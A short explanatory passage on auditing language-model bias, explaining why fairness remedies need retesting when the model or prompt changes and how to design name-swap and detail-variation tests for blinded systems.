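All of these remedies need retesting when the model or the prompt changes. The fairness instruction that helped Gemini 3 Flash biased GPT-4.1 Nano against men, so a hospital that switched models and kept its prompt could introduce a bias while believing it had prevented one. Changes that don't seem technical also call for retesting. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, adding a company's description of its own culture brought the gaps back, and a recruiter might paste such text into a prompt without telling anyone.

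The right retest depends on the remedy. A blinded system will always pass a name-swap test, apart from random variation, because it receives the same file both times. The auditor should instead vary details that the redaction leaves in, such as a language, a club or a college. The auditor should also add details that ought to change the answer, as Aljohani and colleagues did, because a remedy that makes a model ignore a hobby may also make it ignore a symptom.
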